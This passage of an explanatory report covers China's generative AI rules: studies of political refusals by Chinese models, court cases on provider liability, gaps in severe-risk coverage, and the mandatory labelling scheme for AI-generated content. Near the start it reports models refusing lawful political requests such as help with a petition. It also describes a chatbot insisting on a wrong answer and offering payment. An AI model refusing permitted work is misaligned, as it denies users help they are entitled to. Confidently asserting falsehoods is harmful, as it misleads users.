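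Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than regulation. The language of the questions made much less difference than the model's origin, which suggests that Chinese training data isn't the whole cause, since the models would then refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models aren't just less capable or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the measures took effect, refused least. That fits the regulatory explanation, but it is a single model with academic origins. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish cause.

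In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a better design. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests when the setting was China and 24% when it was a foreign country. Kimi, for instance, drafted a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in China to official channels. The models refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government.

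General caution can't easily explain such a large gap between near-identical requests. But American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries, and Chinese filing rules don't explain that. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant. They don't claim to have identified regulation as the cause.

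Other research gives more reasons for care:

- Chinese state media has found its way into training data well beyond China. Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, according to a *Nature* paper that Fortune (2026) reported on.
- The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found leading American models and DeepSeek less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. The board reviews content decisions at Meta.
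- A refusal can be innocent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures, but its count includes some answers in which a model simply didn't know the person.

Even so, regulation is very likely part of the explanation, since the filing standard explicitly requires a test of whether a model refuses certain political questions. The size of its effect is unknown. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues compared the same model before and after filing, which would be a cleaner test.

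The refusals also don't show that companies are breaking the 5% limit. That limit applies to questions the company itself has chosen as ones its service should answer, and these are unlikely to include a request for help with a petition in Beijing.

### What courts expect of providers

Courts have so far not treated "producer" responsibility as automatic liability. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was not (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). Liang sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim.

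The court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so a user has to prove fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The provider had met its duty of care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and by warning users about mistakes, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the courts' direction as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". Liang might have had a better argument under the April draft, which would have required output to be true and accurate.

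Providers can still lose lawsuits over false AI output. An appeal court in Nanjing held one liable for output that damaged a person's reputation, although it did not impose strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

Copyright rulings are less consistent. The Guangzhou Internet Court found a provider liable for images resembling the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but awarded only 10,000 of the 300,000 yuan sought, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held the user liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaints system and copyright terms in its user agreement, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Covington (2026) finds that some judges hold the provider liable whatever the reason for the infringement,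 while others look for fault and ask how much control the provider had. Chinese precedents don't bind other courts, so the split could last.

### Strict or lenient?

Pan and Xu see the measures as extending China's censorship system, in which the state makes companies do the censoring. They write that every Chinese language model needs government approval before release. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) instead presented the final text as a loosening by a government that wanted to compete in AI. Cai and Zhu likewise see more tolerance for immature services, and Sun and Zeng point to three new articles that promote the industry.

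Some Chinese scholars support this more lenient reading. Zou and Zhang (2025) report in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the law professor Wang Liming considers falling behind technologically the greatest danger China faces. They also note that policy statements on the measures consistently put "development" before "security".

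Pan and Xu's claim about approval is broader than the text of the measures. The measures exempt research and internal use, and Article 17 applies only to services that meet the public-opinion test and doesn't contain the word "approval". The claim is much more accurate for public chatbots in practice. Sun and Zeng note that within three weeks of the measures taking effect, eleven companies had reportedly "received approval" to offer their services to the public.

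The missing fines are weak evidence of leniency, because the authorities can suspend a service and higher laws carry fines. A company denied a filing number can also lose far more than 100,000 yuan. The exemptions and the relaxed approach to accuracy are better evidence. The regime is strict about political speech and about who may offer a chatbot to the public, but fairly light on research, business use and ordinary factual mistakes.

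### Severe risks and human-like companions

None of the 31 risk categories covers helping someone build a biological weapon or a model escaping human control. Some questions on weapons could fall under national security or terrorism, but a company can meet the standard's minimums without asking any. China's binding rules mainly address content and security harms, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The exemption for internal use leaves another gap, because a company does not have to file a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

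Chinese institutions do discuss these dangers in non-binding documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. An updated version of the commitments from July 2025 calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. They see the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators are willing to set measurable safety requirements. Adding new categories to an existing test would be easier than building a new system, but measuring whether a model can help make a weapon takes far more expertise than checking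 its answers for banned content.

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other departments extended the system by issuing interim rules on AI services that offer continuous, human-like emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. The rules took effect on 15 July and also use security assessments and algorithm filing, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. Providers must assess a service when they launch it and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and they may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. One human-like service was among the 133 that completed generative AI filing in September and October.

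## How AI-generated content must be labelled

The generative AI measures require labels on images and video, but they leave the method to the deep synthesis provisions, which had taken effect seven months earlier. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), deep synthesis means using generative algorithms, such as deep learning or virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. That takes in much more than deepfakes. Article 23 lists six groups of techniques:

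- generating or editing text, including question-and-answer dialogue
- generating or converting speech
- generating music and other sound
- generating, swapping or manipulating faces and bodies in images and video
- generating, enhancing or restoring other parts of images and video
- building digital people and virtual scenes

Chatbots and apps that sharpen old photos therefore both count as deep synthesis services. The three agencies signed the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

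### Providers, technical supporters and users

The provisions divide responsibility among three parties. For a face-swapping app, the provider is the company that runs the app, the technical supporter is the company that supplies its model, and the user is the person who makes the video.

Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, and may not let unverified users publish. It must also check users' inputs and the service's outputs, keep logs, and report unlawful content to the authorities. If people use the service to spread false information, the provider must act to refute that information. The identity check applies to public chatbots too, even though the generative AI measures don't require one.

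Technical supporters must protect their training data and regularly review their algorithms. A tool needs a security assessment if it generates or edits faces or voices, or if it generates objects or scenes that could affect national security or the national image. The algorithm filing requirement also covers technical supporters, which helps explain why so many companies in the register sell to other businesses.

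Article 14 requires a company that offers face or voice editing to prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice they want to edit and to get that person's separate consent. It doesn't require anyone to check that the user asked. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), describes technical supporters as having to obtain the consent themselves, but the article only obliges them to prompt the user.

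### Two kinds of mark

Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their service generates or edits, in a way that doesn't interfere with use of the content. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous mark if the content could confuse or mislead the public. It covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate or significantly change information.

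The hidden mark later became the implicit label, and the conspicuous mark became the explicit label. The provisions didn't specify how large a conspicuous mark had to be, how long it had to stay on screen, or what information the hidden mark had to contain. Each company could choose its own format, so a platform receiving a video had no standard place to look for a mark. The algorithm provisions already required platforms to label unlabelled synthetic content before passing it on, but gave no method for recognising it.

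The labelling measures and a national standard filled most of these gaps on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates the measures and a CAC official's answers to reporters. The technical requirements are in GB 45438-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). This standard is mandatory, unlike the one for testing chatbots.

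### One video, from the tool to the platform

Suppose someone asks a text-to-video app for a clip of a flooded street. The clip is vertical, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 pixels high.

The app first adds an explicit label, which must be text containing "AI", or the Chinese term for it, plus the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised". The label goes at an edge or corner of the opening frame and must stay visible for at least two seconds at normal speed. Its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels here. The app can repeat the label in the middle or at the end of the clip. The measures also call for a notice around the player, which should help viewers who skip the opening.

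Images need a text label of the same relative size. For written text, a small "AI" mark at the start or end is enough. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", though few listeners are likely to recognise it.

The app then adds the implicit label to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file. The entry's name must include "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, and it contains these fields:

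- `Label`: 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it is
- `ContentProducer`: the name or code of the service that made it
- `ProduceID`: that service's unique number for the file
- `ContentPropagator`: the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- `PropagateID`: the platform's unique number for the file
- `ReservedCode1` and `ReservedCode2`: optional space for security information, such as a digital signature that could reveal tampering

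At first, the two platform fields repeat the details of the service that made the clip. The measures encourage companies to add a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, but don't require one. The CAC official told reporters that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

When the user downloads the clip, the app must make sure that the file includes the explicit label. The user then uploads it to a platform such as Douyin, and must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. The platform has to run its own check as well, which puts the clip in one of three categories:

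| What the platform finds | Category | Notice beside the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the clip as AI-generated | Confirmed | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | Possible | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

In each case the platform adds its own details to the metadata. The scheme gives more weight to a file's metadata than to the user's declaration. If a clip has lost its metadata and the user declares it as AI-generated, the notice says only that it "may be" AI-generated, even if that user made it.

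### Files without a visible label

Under Article 9, a provider may give a user a file with no explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file. A film studio could use this exception to keep a large "AI-generated" mark out of its working footage, but it would have to declare and label the footage before publishing it.

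According to OCPL, ByteDance's services use the exception in different ways. Dramart, which makes short dramas, explains the legal requirements to users who choose unmarked output. Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, watermarks free users' content and gives paying users unmarked files. Making the exception a paid feature gives free users a reason to look for other ways to remove the watermark.

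Article 10 bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools for doing so. Forging would include putting an AI label on real footage to discredit it. The deep synthesis provisions already banned deleting, altering or hiding marks by technical means, whether or not the person acted maliciously. Since the labelling measures rank below those provisions, they presumably can't narrow the older ban.

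### Where the chain breaks

The implicit label is easy to lose, even by accident. According to OCPL, taking a screenshot, converting a file to another format, exporting it from an editing program or moving it between platforms can remove all the metadata. Sellers on Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks, and free tools on the code-sharing site GitHub can also remove them. In the flood example, cutting the first two seconds could remove the only label in the picture.

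Some AI-generated videos are unlabelled from the start. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, produces unmarked output by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. The labelling measures apply to companies that provide internet services, so someone who runs an open model on a home computer doesn't have to label its output. They must still declare the video as AI-generated when they post it, but someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to do so.

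Platforms then have to rely on software and human reviewers to spot AI content, and both make mistakes. Research cited by OCPL found that commercial detectors were 91% accurate on fully AI-generated images but only 55% accurate when AI had changed part of a real photo. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models. Mistaking human work for AI hurts the people who made it. Users of the social platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) complain that their own writing gets flagged, and some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove they made it.

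The standard specifies label height to within a few pixels, but neither it nor the measures set a minimum accuracy for detecting AI-generated content. OCPL describes the regulator's separate guidance on detection as non-binding and vague. The lack of a minimum accuracy is probably the biggest gap in the system, because detection matters most when people don't want to label their content.

### How much AI content carries a label?

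There seems to be no published audit of what share of AI content on Chinese platforms is labelled, and the available evidence is anecdotal. A ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February 2026, and OCPL still found clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat in early June.

Official figures show that many labels were missing, but not how many still are. In March 2026 the CAC acknowledged that inconsistent standards between platforms had let AI content go unlabelled (Yang, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, 2026). In May it ordered platforms to make uploaders label short videos before publishing them. Uploaders must now choose from a required list of labels, which also covers fictional content, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling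 for short videos* (2026) reports that the CAC had tried the system on 12 platforms and also told platforms to go back through older videos in batches.

By 10 July, platforms had added or corrected labels on more than 1.27 million short videos and removed another 241,000, according to MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026). Users upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet, according to OCPL. Two months of corrections equalled about 1% of one day's uploads, although nobody knows how many of those uploads needed correcting.

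Western platforms don't have a good record of labelling either. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that only about half of the content with AI-generated imagery on TikTok had an AI label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The labelling was inconsistent and often poor. Someone could run the same test in China by posting files from Jimeng and other generators on Douyin and Weibo, with and without their metadata. This would show much more about compliance than the number of videos removed does.

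### What labels do to readers

A visible label can work as intended and still have little effect on what people believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages that were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three cases.

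In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on universal basic income, labels made people rate the content as less accurate and engage with it less, but didn't change their support for the policy. The label's design may also matter. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of ten label designs. All ten made people think the content was AI-generated or edited, but people trusted some designs more than others.

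Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, used data from a video platform instead of a survey. They compared video categories with a lot of AI content to categories with little, before and after the platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the policy, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. If these findings are confirmed, creators lose less by labelling than they may fear. The results are preliminary, though, and labelled videos may get more engagement because creators who label their work also make better videos.

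None of these studies tested the labels that the Chinese standard prescribes. They also provide little evidence about the fake disaster footage and cloned voices that worry the CAC. An AI label on a video of a flood gives viewers important information about whether the flood happened, whereas an argument about tax policy can be equally good whoever wrote it.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings to apps, orders to correct problems and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). The labelling measures had taken effect less than three months earlier.

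A much larger action followed on 12 February 2026, when the CAC published cases involving unlabelled content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The cases included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents. The content was on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). Much of it would have been unlawful even with a label, so the totals don't show how strictly the CAC treats harmless AI videos that lack one.

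In those cases the reported penalties fell on account holders. On 28 April the CAC announced action against a company that makes the tools, targeting three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, whose international version is CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters; and Jimeng AI. All three had failed to label AI content effectively, which the CAC said violated the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the people responsible.

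Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so fines on individual managers are possible. Of the three texts the CAC cited, only the Cybersecurity Law sets its own fines.

The wider AI campaign that began two days later also covered labelling. By early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That total also includes violent and vulgar content, and Xinhua gives no separate figure for missing labels.

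### Stricter labels for dramas and digital humans

Some newer rules go further for some kinds of content. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of a micro-drama made with AI has had to carry a notice in a prominent place, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Micro-dramas are series of very short episodes, watched mostly on phones.

The CAC proposed a stricter label on 3 April 2026, in draft rules on digital virtual humans such as virtual presenters, AI actors and virtual idols. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen for as long as the figure appears. An ordinary AI video can meet the standard with a two-second label. The draft also covers virtual figures controlled by a human performer, and would protect that performer's personal information and freedom to choose a job.

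The draft would also tighten the rules on consent. It bans anyone from modelling a digital human on a real person's face or voice without that person's consent, and requires the digital human to be deleted if the person withdraws consent. The deep synthesis provisions only require companies to prompt users to ask the person for consent.

The consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). The rules were still a draft on 5 August, when Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, called in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) for them to take effect soon, with detailed penalties. No final version appears to have followed.
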